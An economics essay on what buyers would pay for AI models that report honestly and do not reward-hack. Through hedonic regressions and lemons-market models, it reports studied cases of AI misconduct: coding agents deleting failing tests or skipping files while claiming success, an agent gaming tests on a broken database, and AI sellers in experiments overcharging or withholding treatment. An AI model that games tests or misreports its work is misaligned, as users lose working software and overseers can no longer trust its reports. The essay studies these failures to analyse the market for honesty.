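# Measuring how much users pay for AI that is honest and does not reward-hack

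## What would count as paying for honesty

Willingness to pay is the most that a buyer would give for a product or an improvement in it. Economists estimate it for many qualities that aren't priced separately, such as the safety of a car or the quiet of a street. The same methods can in principle estimate how much more people and companies would pay for an honest AI model, one that truthfully reports what it knows and what it has done. Developers present honesty as part of the product. Anthropic, for example, names it in the constitution for its Claude models as a core aspect of the character it wants them to have, as Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward note in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026). How much customers pay for honesty is much less clear, because the market seldom offers two models that differ only in that respect.

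The question is easiest to see with coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run programs for a user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which a user asked an agent to update integration tests, which automatically check whether the parts of a program work together. When one test kept failing, the agent deleted it, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then gave the user a summary with a tick beside the line "Integration Tests Converted".

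If the agent had admitted the failure, the test would still not have been converted. The buyer would have received the same code plus one true sentence, and how much they would have paid for that sentence depends on what they would have done differently after reading it. A team about to release the program might have held it back and avoided a bad week, while someone building a throwaway prototype might not have cared.

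### Honesty, accuracy, sycophancy and reward hacking

Honesty is a model's tendency to report what it believes, how sure it is and what it actually did. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from accuracy. A model is accurate when its belief about a proposition is true. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept that statement as true. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. They then raise the same proposition in a prompt that gives the model a motive to misstate it, and compare the two answers.

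On these definitions a model can be honest and wrong. If it says that a software library handles time zones correctly, and believes this, but the library does not, the model is inaccurate but is not lying. A model can also be accurate and dishonest. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of that generation, scored 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty under pressure in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Those models are now old, but the distinction matters for any study of prices, because a buyer who pays more for a model that knows more is not necessarily paying for honesty.

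Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods, which leaves out much of what a buyer would call dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss an old example from linguistics. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Her answer is dishonest because she tells John less than the exchange requires. Coding agents can mislead in the same way, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) therefore sorts incomplete work by what the agent told the user. The researchers asked agents to review a set of files. When an agent skipped some, they classed the run as an admission if the agent disclosed it, an omission if the agent didn't mention it, and an overclaim if the agent claimed to have covered every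 file. In about four out of five incomplete runs, the agent did not tell the user, according to NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*. Runs that overclaimed also missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that opened every file. Skipping files presumably caused most of those misses, and an admission would not have found the defects, but the user would have known where to look.

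Sometimes nobody can say whether a false report was dishonest. One agent in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one that the user's request depended on. That may have been an honest mistake. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts a report as overselling if it would mislead a reasonable user while the accurate information was available to the agent in its own logs, tool outputs or reasoning. Even with logs, the motive can be unclear. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and could not determine the cause in 48% of the episodes where an agent misreported its own work. A buyer with a broken program loses the same amount whether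 the agent was dishonest or mistaken, so some of what people would pay for "honesty" is payment for more careful checking by the agent.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user more than the facts support. It need not involve a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it by whether affirming the user displaces the model's independent judgment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a false claim although it answers a neutral question correctly, from sycophantic praise, which can accompany a correct answer. For example, a model might accurately mark a student's integral as correct, then say on that basis alone that the student has a rare mathematical gift. Some users will like this and may pay more for a model that does it, which is one reason it is not obvious in advance whether the honesty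 premium is positive or negative.

An AI reward-hacks when it satisfies the test or score people use to judge its work without doing the work they wanted. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells a case from computer scientist Ion Stoica in which an agent made a simple database about six times faster, but the database had stopped storing data. It still passed its tests because the test values followed a predictable pattern, and the agent had the program calculate each expected answer instead of looking it up. Agents can also change the tests or the expected outputs, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls test-oracle tampering. Some edits to tests only fix bugs, so the rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* is based on whether the edited test can still distinguish working code from broken code. Researchers can detect hacking by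 keeping some tests hidden and measuring how much worse the agent does on them, as in *SpecBench* (2026). They can also write tests that contradict the instructions, so that any pass is a cheat, as in *ImpossibleBench* (2025).

Reward hacking and dishonesty often occur together, as with the deleted test, but a buyer could care more about avoiding one than the other. An agent that hard-codes the expected answers and says so is reward hacking, but it is being honest. Dishonesty can also occur without hacking, as when an agent writes sound code and then falsely claims to have run checks on it. If the task is impossible, an agent that doesn't hack still cannot deliver the work, and the only useful thing it can offer is a truthful report.

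### Four amounts that are easy to confuse

Suppose a software firm gives an agent 100 tasks a month and can choose between two agents that each fail on 5% of them. The honest agent admits every failure. Its rival reports all five failures as successes. A hidden failure costs the firm $40 more than an admitted one, mostly in developers' time spent tracing a fault that nobody expected. Write n for the number of tasks, q for the failure rate, h for the share of failures that the rival hides and L for the extra loss from each. The honest agent is then worth more to the firm by

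n × q × h × L = 100 × 0.05 × 1 × $40 = $200 a month.

This assumes the firm has no cheaper protection. If it could reliably check each task for less than $2, it would do that and pay correspondingly less for honesty.

Suppose the firm thinks the rival agent hides only one failure in five. Several developers sell honest agents, and honesty costs each of them $10 per customer per month to supply. Each hidden failure also costs the firm's own customers $60 in lost data and interrupted service, and the firm never compensates them. The example then gives four different answers to what honesty is worth.

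| Quantity | Per month | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay on present beliefs | $40 | The firm sets h at 0.2 |
| Willingness to pay once the firm knows the truth | $200 | The true h is 1 |
| Price premium in the market | $10 | Competition pulls the premium down to the cost of supply |
| Value to society | $500 | $200 to the firm and $300 to its customers, before the $10 cost of supply |

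The price premium is the extra amount that a product with some property sells for. It is the easiest of these to observe and the least informative about the others. If honesty cost nothing to supply, competition could push the premium to zero while the firm still gained $200. The premium could also be zero because buyers cannot tell which agent is honest, even after using it. Conversely, a firm that trusts a misleading advertisement may pay for honesty it never receives.

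The $40 loss in the example is working time, which is realistic for failures that users notice. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of the episodes in which a developer pushed back against an agent, the only losses were effort and trust, with no damage to the system. But they could count an episode only if the developer noticed and complained in the session. Such data mostly exclude the failures that a developer misses until customers find them, which are the ones for which honesty would be worth most.

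The value of honesty to society can differ from a buyer's willingness to pay for it in sign as well as size. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty is always toward someone. In their example, an accountant promises the boss to lie to the auditors and then does so, which keeps the promise to the boss but deceives the auditors. Similarly, a contractor whose client pays for passing tests may want an agent that is scrupulously honest with the contractor but less honest with the client. Such a buyer would pay to avoid some kinds of honesty, and other people would be harmed as a result.

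### Whose preferences, and how anyone learns of them

A revealed preference is a valuation inferred from choices with real consequences, such as a company's move to a more expensive model. A stated preference comes from answers to hypothetical questions, such as how much more the company would pay for a model that never hid a failure. Purchases involve real money but reflect what buyers believed at the time, so in the example they could show at most the $40. Survey researchers can get closer to the $200 by first telling people how each agent behaves, but the respondents never have to pay.

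The two kinds of evidence already seem to conflict for AI. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, users say that honesty is among the properties they value most, yet their in-the-moment feedback rewards the opposite. Users may still mean what they say, because someone who approves a flattering answer often does not know that it is flattering, and clicking on approval costs no money. Such feedback shows which answer pleased the user, but it cannot settle which model the user would pay for after learning what each one does.

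Buyers also differ, and a market price reflects the marginal buyer, the one who is only just willing to buy. Suppose 100 firms all know how the two agents behave. Twenty let agents work unattended and value honesty at $200 a month, fifty check most of the output anyway and value it at $10, and thirty build prototypes and would pay nothing extra. The average valuation is $45. At a premium of $10, the fifty firms that check most of the output are the marginal buyers. An economist who took their $10 as the value of honesty to the typical buyer would miss most of the $4,500 total, of which $4,000 comes from the twenty firms that let agents work unattended. The marginal buyers change with the price. At a premium of $200, only those twenty would buy, and honesty would appear very valuable.

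### How developers sell AI

Developers offer access to their models in several forms, and some provide better evidence than others of how much users value a model. A person who picks one chatbot's free tier over another's shows which they prefer, and perhaps a willingness to put up with advertisements or usage limits, but not how much they would pay.

Monthly plans charge a fixed fee for use up to some limit and often let subscribers choose among several models. Suppose a $20 plan includes two models, and a subscriber values the more honest one at $60 a month and the other at $30. If the developer replaced the more honest model with the other one, this person would lose $30 of value a month but keep the subscription, so neither the price nor the number of subscribers would change. The fee shows only that the whole plan is worth at least $20 a month to each person who freely chooses it. Records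 of which model subscribers pick are more useful, though developers hold most of them. They are especially useful where one model uses up the monthly allowance faster than another, because choosing that model means giving up some use.

Software companies and other heavy users often pay by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Each model has its own list price, the published price before discounts, which usually differs between input and output text. Of the ways to pay, this one ties a price most directly to a particular model. But buyers want finished tasks, and token counts are a poor measure of those. An agent that opens half the files and reports a complete review tends to run up a smaller bill than one that reads them all, so the overclaiming agent looks cheaper per reported success.

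Large organisations negotiate contracts that often bundle volume discounts with terms on security, data handling and support. The price is usually confidential, and even someone who saw it could not easily work out how much of it was for each item. The person who signs the contract also rarely uses the model, so a developer who discovers that the model deleted a test may have no say in the renewal.

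### Why the amount matters

If buyers pay for honesty, developers can earn money by supplying it, and competition will push them to improve it. Otherwise, the incentive must come from elsewhere, such as legal liability, regulation, or the developers' own scruples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws on long experience with agents that oversold their work, predicts that problems that are easy to notice and measure will improve fairly quickly. It expresses doubt that commercial incentives alone will solve the ones that are hard to measure.

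The four amounts point to different remedies. If buyers would pay $200 if they knew the truth but offer $40 because they do not, better information would help, such as published tests, outside audits, or a record of each agent's past claims. If even a well-informed buyer would pay far less than honesty is worth to everyone, information will not close the gap. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies a related problem with an economic model in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents that may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. Diversion makes the remaining useful capacity more valuable in production, which moves prices in a direction that restrains diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that falls on everyone, and that risk weakens the restraint because it reduces the return to production more than the agent's reward from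 diverting. With parameter values that AI models judged plausible, diversion stays fairly low for now. Diverting computing capacity is different from misreporting work, so the result does not carry over directly, but in both cases the amount a buyer pays can leave out harm to other people.

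## When a seller can charge more for honesty

Buyers can pay extra for honesty only if they can recognise it. Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search attributes, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience attributes, which become clear only in use. The style of a dress is a search attribute, and the taste of a brand of tinned tuna is an experience attribute. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence attributes, which the buyer cannot verify even after using the product. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, since a patient who recovers well still does not know whether the operation was necessary.

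The list price of an AI model is a search attribute, but most forms of dishonesty are harder to judge. A buyer can expose an invented citation by looking for the article, and a false claim that the tests passed by rerunning them. Users of the fast database that had stopped storing data would have noticed when they next looked for an old record. An unfinished code review is harder to catch, because a defect in an unopened file may surface months later, and the developer who fixes it probably won't trace it to the review. Buyers may never discover a well-disguised reward hack, since the code passes every test they have. Sycophancy is often a credence attribute too, because someone who gets flattering advice doesn't see what a franker model would have said, and may rate the advice highly until someone shows them the truth.

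Whether a seller can charge more for honesty depends largely on how much of the agent's work the buyer can see. A firm needs the agent's logs, not just a summary, to see which files it opened.

An agent's honesty is hard to check even when each of its reports is easy to check, because honesty depends on how often the agent misreports. Suppose one agent falsely reports success on 2% of tasks and another on 10%. A buyer who thoroughly checks 20 tasks would find no false reports 67% of the time with the better agent and 12% of the time with the worse one. If the buyer initially thought they were equally likely to have either agent, then after finding no false reports they would still put the chance of having the worse one at about 15%. By the time they had checked enough tasks to be confident, the developer might have replaced the model.

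### What happens when buyers cannot tell

Suppose an agent falsely reports success on 10% of its tasks. Each false report costs the buyer $50, and an honest report of failure costs nothing. A buyer who knows this would pay up to 0.10 × $50 = $5 more per task for an equally capable agent that admitted its failures. A buyer who believes the rate is 2% would pay only $1 more. If buyers cannot tell which sellers are honest, they have no reason to pay an honest seller more.

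George Akerlof showed in 1970 that hidden quality can also drive good products out of a market. In his example, sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and withdraw, which reduces the average quality and lowers the price again.

The same can happen with agents. Suppose an honest agent is worth $20 a task to buyers and costs $18 to supply, while a dishonest one is worth $15 and costs $14. If half the agents on sale are honest, an agent picked at random is worth $17.50 on average. That is less than the $18 an honest agent costs to supply, so honest developers leave, and buyers then pay at most $15 for the dishonest agents that remain. Nobody supplies honest agents, even though honesty would add $5 of value per task and $4 of cost. Honest developers can stay only if buyers believe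 that at least 60% of agents are honest.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a market of this kind for 330 online participants. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy scores, which were high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. Another group faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one.

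Participants who saw only names learned little about how common lemons were, even over 30 rounds. They used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems.

The experiment's payments allow a rough estimate of what the scores were worth. A correct decision earned 30 coins, and Erlei and colleagues assumed that people deciding alone would be right 55% of the time. On those figures, a buyer who always made the best choice would gain 3.9 coins per decision from seeing the scores when three systems were lemons, and 3 coins when six were. When nine were lemons, which was almost all of them, the scores would be worth nothing, because most high-scoring systems would be lemons and the buyer would do better alone. With three or six lemons, participants got most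 of the possible benefit from the imperfect scores, earning 3.6 and 2.4 coins more per decision than participants without them. With nine, they earned 0.8 coins more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

However, people who could identify the good system with certainty gave it only 58% of their decisions, and earned nearly a fifth less than if they had always used it. A low premium for a visible quality therefore does not prove that the quality is worth little. The experiment could not measure a premium because prices were fixed. Its bad systems were also inaccurate rather than dishonest.

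### Experiments with sellers who can cheat

In many credence markets the seller also decides what the buyer needs, as a mechanic or a doctor does. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied what happens when an AI takes the seller's place. Each buyer had a problem, equally likely to be big or small, and could not tell which. Solving it was worth 10 to the buyer. The seller could supply a cheap treatment, which cost 2 and solved only small problems, or an expensive one, which cost 6 and solved both. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers then chose a seller or stayed out of the market and kept 1.6.

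The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with instructions to maximise the seller's earnings. When no rule prevented it, the AI always supplied the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Between 44% and 50% of buyers approached AI sellers, compared with 66% who approached human sellers. A rule requiring sellers to solve the problem removed the difference, with 77% to 78% of buyers approaching sellers whether they were AI or human.

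Another of Erlei's experiments comes closer to showing what buyers will pay for honesty. Human sellers could delegate to the AI and choose its objective. Without rules, an AI told to maximise the seller's earnings charged 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one. An AI told to maximise the joint earnings of buyer and seller charged 4 and 8. When buyers saw the prices but not the objectives, 53% of sellers chose an AI that maximised their own earnings and 20% chose one that maximised joint earnings. When buyers also saw the objectives, the shares were 11% and 58%.

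Buyers accepted higher posted prices from sellers they had reason to trust, but the difference in what they actually paid was smaller. The self-interested AI always charged 5, while an AI that treated and charged honestly would collect 6 on average. Honest treatment also cost 2 more on average to supply, so honest sellers earned less per customer. Their reward came from having more customers, so comparing only prices would miss most of it.

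Sellers as a group could still earn more by not telling buyers the AI's objective. Without other rules, when every delegated AI was self-interested and buyers did not know this, sellers earned 1.9 each and buyers earned 1.2. When sellers could choose the objective and buyers could see it, sellers earned 1.5 and buyers earned 2.9. The experimenters guaranteed that the stated objectives were true, but most buyers of AI have no such guarantee.

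A buyer might believe that an agent misreports 2% of the time when the true figure is 10%, perhaps because people expect AI to behave as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked 300 people in the United States to make nine choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for accuracy. In one game, two players each chose whether to cooperate, and each could earn more by not cooperating, whatever the other did. In this game, 57% of participants cooperated. Participants predicted on average that the AI would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time.

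In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. People also projected their own tastes onto the AI, so those who gave away more money expected it to be more generous. People with more experience of AI did not predict noticeably better. The choices were about preferences and none tested honesty, but a developer who would admit to deleting a test might make the same mistake and assume that an agent would too.

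He and colleagues also use a theoretical model to show how such a mistake can cause an improvement in an AI to harm users. Suppose a user can make a quick decision with an expected loss of 1, and researching the decision properly would not be worthwhile. The loss from delegating is the square of the gap between what the AI does and what the user would want, but the user perceives only half the gap. If the gap is 2.1, the user expects a loss of about 1.1 from delegating and decides alone. If the developer then narrows the gap to 1.9, the user expects a loss of about 0.9 and delegates, but the actual loss is about 3.6. Users with correct beliefs would not have delegated to either version. By the same logic, making a dishonest agent slightly more honest could lead users to trust it more than they should.

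### Why a $5 benefit may earn no premium

Suppose now that buyers can recognise honest agents perfectly and value honesty at $5 a task. Dishonest agents still cost $14 to supply, and they sell at that price. The premium for honesty depends on how much honesty costs to supply and how many developers can supply it.

| Market | Premium per task |
|---|---|
| Many developers supply honesty at no extra cost | $0 |
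| Many developers supply honesty at an extra cost of $4 | $4 |
| Only one developer supplies honesty | Up to $5 |

If honesty is free to supply, a developer that charges $1 more for it loses its customers to an equally honest rival. The price of an honest agent falls to $14, and buyers keep the whole $5 that honesty is worth to them. Nobody would then pay more than $9 for a dishonest agent, which is less than it costs to supply, so dishonest agents disappear and there is no second price to compare. An economist needs other evidence, such as what buyers believe or how often the agents on sale misreport, to tell this market apart from one in which buyers cannot recognise honesty.

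The company that trains a model often doesn't bear the losses from its mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. The AI lowers each firm's costs but sometimes causes an accident, for example by giving a customer unqualified legal advice, and the firm bears the loss. Accidents become rarer as the provider and the firms invest in safety training, though each further investment helps less. The provider invests first, then bargains with each firm over the fee it will charge. The firms then decide how much to invest themselves and compete for customers.

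In this model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still profits from safety because firms will pay more for safer AI. It receives only part of the gain. If it charges by subscription and has half the bargaining power, an improvement worth $5 to a firm raises the fee by $2.50. The provider may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry, even though the firms would together pay for more. The firms themselves generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, since a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider also earns less from safety when firms can supply it themselves. While they still add their own training, the provider's investment mostly replaces theirs, and it collects a share of the training costs they save.

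Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges per token, because per-token fees discourage firms from using the model and leave the provider with less of the gain. Minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones lower profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

The model leaves out the main difficulty with honesty, which is that buyers cannot see it. Firms in the model know how safe the AI is, and every accident appears in their costs. A false report that nobody discovers, or that a firm blames on its own staff, would give the provider no such incentive. The main version also has only one provider, so competition cannot remove the premium. It assumes identical firms and perfect enforcement of regulation, and its welfare measure does not directly count the harm accidents do to consumers.

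Pinter asks whether market prices can restrain a dishonest agent when no honest one is available. Each firm's owner knows that its agent's objective includes a proxy score, such as passing an evaluation, as well as profit. The owner cannot choose a different agent or control how this one uses its computing capacity. When agents throughout the economy divert capacity to the proxy, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable, which restrains further diversion.

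The risk of a shared loss weakens this restraint, so expectations of diversion can be self-fulfilling. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy could settle with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity, depending on what they expect others to do. In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification. If all owners verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off.

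Owners in the model know how their agents behave, so there is no lemons problem. They also cannot switch to a more honest agent, so there is no premium for honesty. Even if nobody pays for honesty, falling wages can partly restrain reward hacking in the model, but only if the agents already care about profit.

### Making honesty visible

A developer with a reputation for honesty risks future profits by cheating, as long as buyers eventually find out and honest sales are profitable. Suppose the only honest developer in the earlier example charges $19 a task and makes a profit of $1. If it secretly switched to the dishonest agent, it would make $5 a task. If a buyer took 100 tasks to discover this and then left, the developer would have made $500. Staying honest would earn more only if the developer expected to sell that buyer more than 500 tasks.

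With many honest rivals, the price falls to $18 and a developer has no profit to lose by cheating. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that reputation can sustain quality only if buyers pay more than the quality costs to supply. Competition that lowers the premium can therefore also remove the reason to stay honest, unless honesty costs nothing to supply. Reputation is even weaker for credence attributes, because buyers may never find out that the developer cheated.

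Reputation may also work less well when AI agents do the buying. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) ran the market for treatments over 16 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller. In an earlier experiment with people, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, sellers withheld the treatment needed for a big problem 73% of the time when buyers could not recognise them from one round to the next, and 64% when they could. AI sellers told to maximise their own earnings withheld it every time in both cases. Being able to recognise these sellers lowered the AI buyers' earnings from $160 per market to $55, below the $102 they would have made by staying out. When the sellers had no stated objective, cheating fell from almost 100% to 87%, and buyers earned more. Erlei and Meub found that the AI buyers paid attention mainly to price and did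 little to punish dishonesty. However, each buyer could remember only its own dealings, and a public record might have helped more.

Labels are another way to inform buyers. If honesty were easy to prove, the most honest developer would publish its record, the next most honest would follow so that buyers did not assume it was worse, and eventually only the least honest would stay silent. In practice, Erlei and colleagues note, sellers often disclose selectively or hide bad news in complex information. They cite evidence that prominent hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner restaurants, but also that public report cards in healthcare led providers to select patients by risk. Developers could respond similarly to an honesty label by training models specifically to pass the test behind it.

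Even a flawed label can keep honest agents on the market. Suppose that in the earlier example every honest agent earns the label and so does a third of the dishonest ones. If half of all agents are honest, three out of four labelled agents are honest, and a labelled agent is worth $18.75 to buyers, which covers the $18 cost of an honest agent. If only a fifth of all agents are honest, a labelled agent is worth about $17.10, which is less than that cost, so honest developers still leave.

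Outside auditors can check more, because they can examine logs and run tests the developer has never seen. Their findings are credible if their fee does not depend on the result, they test the version on sale, and the agent cannot tell that it is being audited. The developer must also lose enough when caught to make dishonesty unprofitable. If auditors check 1% of tasks and the agent misreports 10%, they will find about one false report in every 1,000 tasks. A dishonest developer saves $4,000 over those 1,000 tasks, so each discovery must cost it more than $4,000 in fines or lost sales.

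A developer can also offer a warranty that pays the buyer $50 for every false report of success. This costs an honest developer nothing, but it adds $5 a task to a dishonest developer's costs, raising them from $14 to $19, so the dishonest developer can no longer undercut an honest rival at $18. The offer is a credible sign of honesty if the developer can afford to pay and buyers can prove their claims, and the price of the warranty would also be evidence of how often the agent misreports. If buyers can prove only half of the false reports, the dishonest developer's cost is $16.50, and it can offer the same warranty and still charge less than the honest one. In this example, the warranty works only if buyers can prove at least 80% of false reports, which they could hardly do with well-disguised reward hacks.

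If a developer guarantees the result, buyers can make claims more easily because they only have to show that the work failed, not that the agent misreported it. Erlei's experiment had a perfectly enforced guarantee of this kind, a rule that sellers had to solve the problem. But guaranteeing the result would also make developers pay for failures that their agents honestly admitted, so the price of the guarantee would reflect the agent's capability as well as its honesty.

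## Estimating a price for honesty from list prices

Prices and benchmark scores for AI models are both public, so the cheapest way to look for an honesty premium is to check whether more honest models list for more. Economists do this with a hedonic regression, which relates the prices of products to their characteristics and so gives each characteristic an implicit price. With enough house sales, for example, an economist can estimate how much more a similar house costs on a quiet street. For AI models the equation would be

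log(price) = a + b × capability + c × honesty + month effect + error.

The month effects account for changes that affect every model at once, such as cheaper chips. The coefficient c is roughly the proportional difference in price between two equally capable models sold in the same month whose honesty scores differ by one unit. For example, if the honesty score is the percentage of its failures that a model admits, and c is 0.002, a model that admits every failure would list for about 22% more than an equally capable one that admits none.

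No published study appears to have estimated c for either honesty or hallucination (a model confidently stating something false). Economists have estimated the rest of the equation, and their results show that c would be hard to estimate and interpret.

### What the coefficient would mean

The theory comes from Rosen's *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974), which models a market where many competing sellers offer so many versions of a product that buyers can choose almost any combination of characteristics. Each buyer picks the version at which a little more of a characteristic would add as much to the price as it is worth to them. Each seller picks the version at which a little more would add as much to the price as to the cost of making it.

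Suppose an agent that hides 5% of its failures costs $2 a month more than one that hides 6%. A firm that chose the 5% agent values the improvement at about $2, and the developer spends about $2 to supply it. Firms that chose an agent that hides 10% value the same improvement at less than $2, and firms that bought a nearly perfect agent probably value it at more. The regression estimates only the $2 price difference, not how much each of these groups would pay. Rosen warned that price data of this kind generally contain less information than people suppose.

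There are two exceptions. If all sellers have the same costs, price differences equal cost differences, however much buyers would have paid. If all buyers have the same tastes, price differences equal what the characteristic is worth to them. In the earlier example, buyers valued honesty at $5 a task and dishonest agents sold for $14. With many honest developers, an honest agent sold for $18, and a regression would give honesty a coefficient of 0.25, the natural log of 18/14. If a single honest developer charged $19, the coefficient would be 0.31, even though buyers still valued honesty at $5.

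The extra dollar the single developer charges is a markup over cost. Robert Feenstra's *Exact Hedonic Price Indexes* (1995) shows that markups act as an omitted variable in a hedonic regression and bias its coefficients. This is a serious problem for AI because few developers sell the most capable models. If a developer with a strong brand charges a high markup and also trains honest models, c will include part of the markup.

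Using only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would avoid most markups but would not work well for estimating the price of honesty. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) analyse these models separately in *The Price of Progress* because competition between the companies that host them should keep prices close to the cost of hardware. A model becomes honest or dishonest in training, and an honest one probably costs about as much to run as a dishonest one of the same size. Competition between hosts would therefore push c towards zero even if every buyer cared about honesty.

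Buyers also see things the researcher does not, such as how fast a model is or how often the service fails. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, show that the slope of a hedonic regression can equal buyers' average willingness to pay for a little more of a characteristic, but only under conditions such as independence between observed and unobserved characteristics. A developer that tests its models carefully may sell agents with fewer false reports and also run a service with fewer outages, in which case c would include some of the value of reliability. The researcher could remove stable differences between companies by adding a separate constant for each developer, but this would also remove any premium a company earns from a general reputation for honesty.

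Rosen also assumes that everyone perceives the same amount of each characteristic in a given product. That is reasonable for the floor area of a house, but not for a quality that buyers often cannot check. Even a perfect regression could reveal only roughly the $40 a month that the software firm in the first example would pay given its current beliefs, not the $200.

Rosen proposed a second stage to estimate buyers' demand from implicit prices. The researcher calculates how much a little more honesty would have added to the price of the product each buyer chose, then relates that amount to facts about buyers, such as their income, and about sellers, such as their costs. This requires records of who bought what, which a price list does not contain.

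### What regressions on AI prices have found

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI list prices. It covers text and code models sold through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software call a model directly. The November 2026 version uses 21,024 monthly prices, mostly recovered from archived web pages, for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu regresses the log of price on capability and month effects, which is the equation above without the honesty term. The study therefore cannot show whether honest models cost more, but anyone estimating c would need similar price data and would have to control for capability in a similar way.

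No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu estimates each model's capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners may need to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

logit(score) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error,

where the logit of a proportion p is log(p / (1 − p)). Difficulty and discrimination belong to the benchmark, and discrimination is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with enough scores from before and after July 2024 serve as anchors that link older models to newer ones. The result is a capability estimate for 782 models, of which 500 also have usable prices.

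From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89). An index that follows the price of each individual model fell by only 7% a year (0.07 in logs), and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Buyers got more for their money because new models were more capable and cost about the same as the ones they surpassed. Half of the decline in the price of a given level of capability came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. That price did not fall from January to July 2026.

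Developers tend to release better models at about the same price as earlier ones. If they treat honesty the same way, making a model more honest will rarely raise its price.

Zhu also found that the implicit price of capability depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the nine anchors Zhu could test worked differently for models released in different years, as one would expect if some models had seen the questions in training. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. But when Zhu ignored error in the capability estimates, dropping them lowered the price of one standard deviation of capability from 1.00 to 0.48 in logs, and the annual fall in quality-adjusted prices from 0.89 to 0.38. Under the method Zhu chose in advance, which allows for that error but tends to understate the price of capability,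 the annual fall went from 0.51 to 0.34, and the new interval included zero.

Other studies also find large declines. Zhu cites an OECD index that covers more kinds of AI and fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 0.88 a year in natural logs. Gundlach and colleagues regressed the cost of running a benchmark on the model's score and the date, again with no term for honesty. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, they found that the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

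A study of honesty would do better to measure the cost of a whole task, as Gundlach and colleagues do, than the price of a token, because agents that skip work also use fewer tokens. Zhu tried to build a price index per completed task, but the token counts all dated from the summer of 2026, and the results were too imprecise to show whether the price had risen or fallen.

The nearest published comparison of price with honesty is *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 30 models would use software tools to carry out harmful workplace requests, such as setting a recruitment filter to show only male candidates. The most expensive group of models had the lowest median rate of harmful actions, but the rate did not fall steadily with price. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which cost $0.24 per million tokens, acted harmfully in 0.56% of trials, compared with 1.22% for Sabiá-4,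 which cost $3.25.

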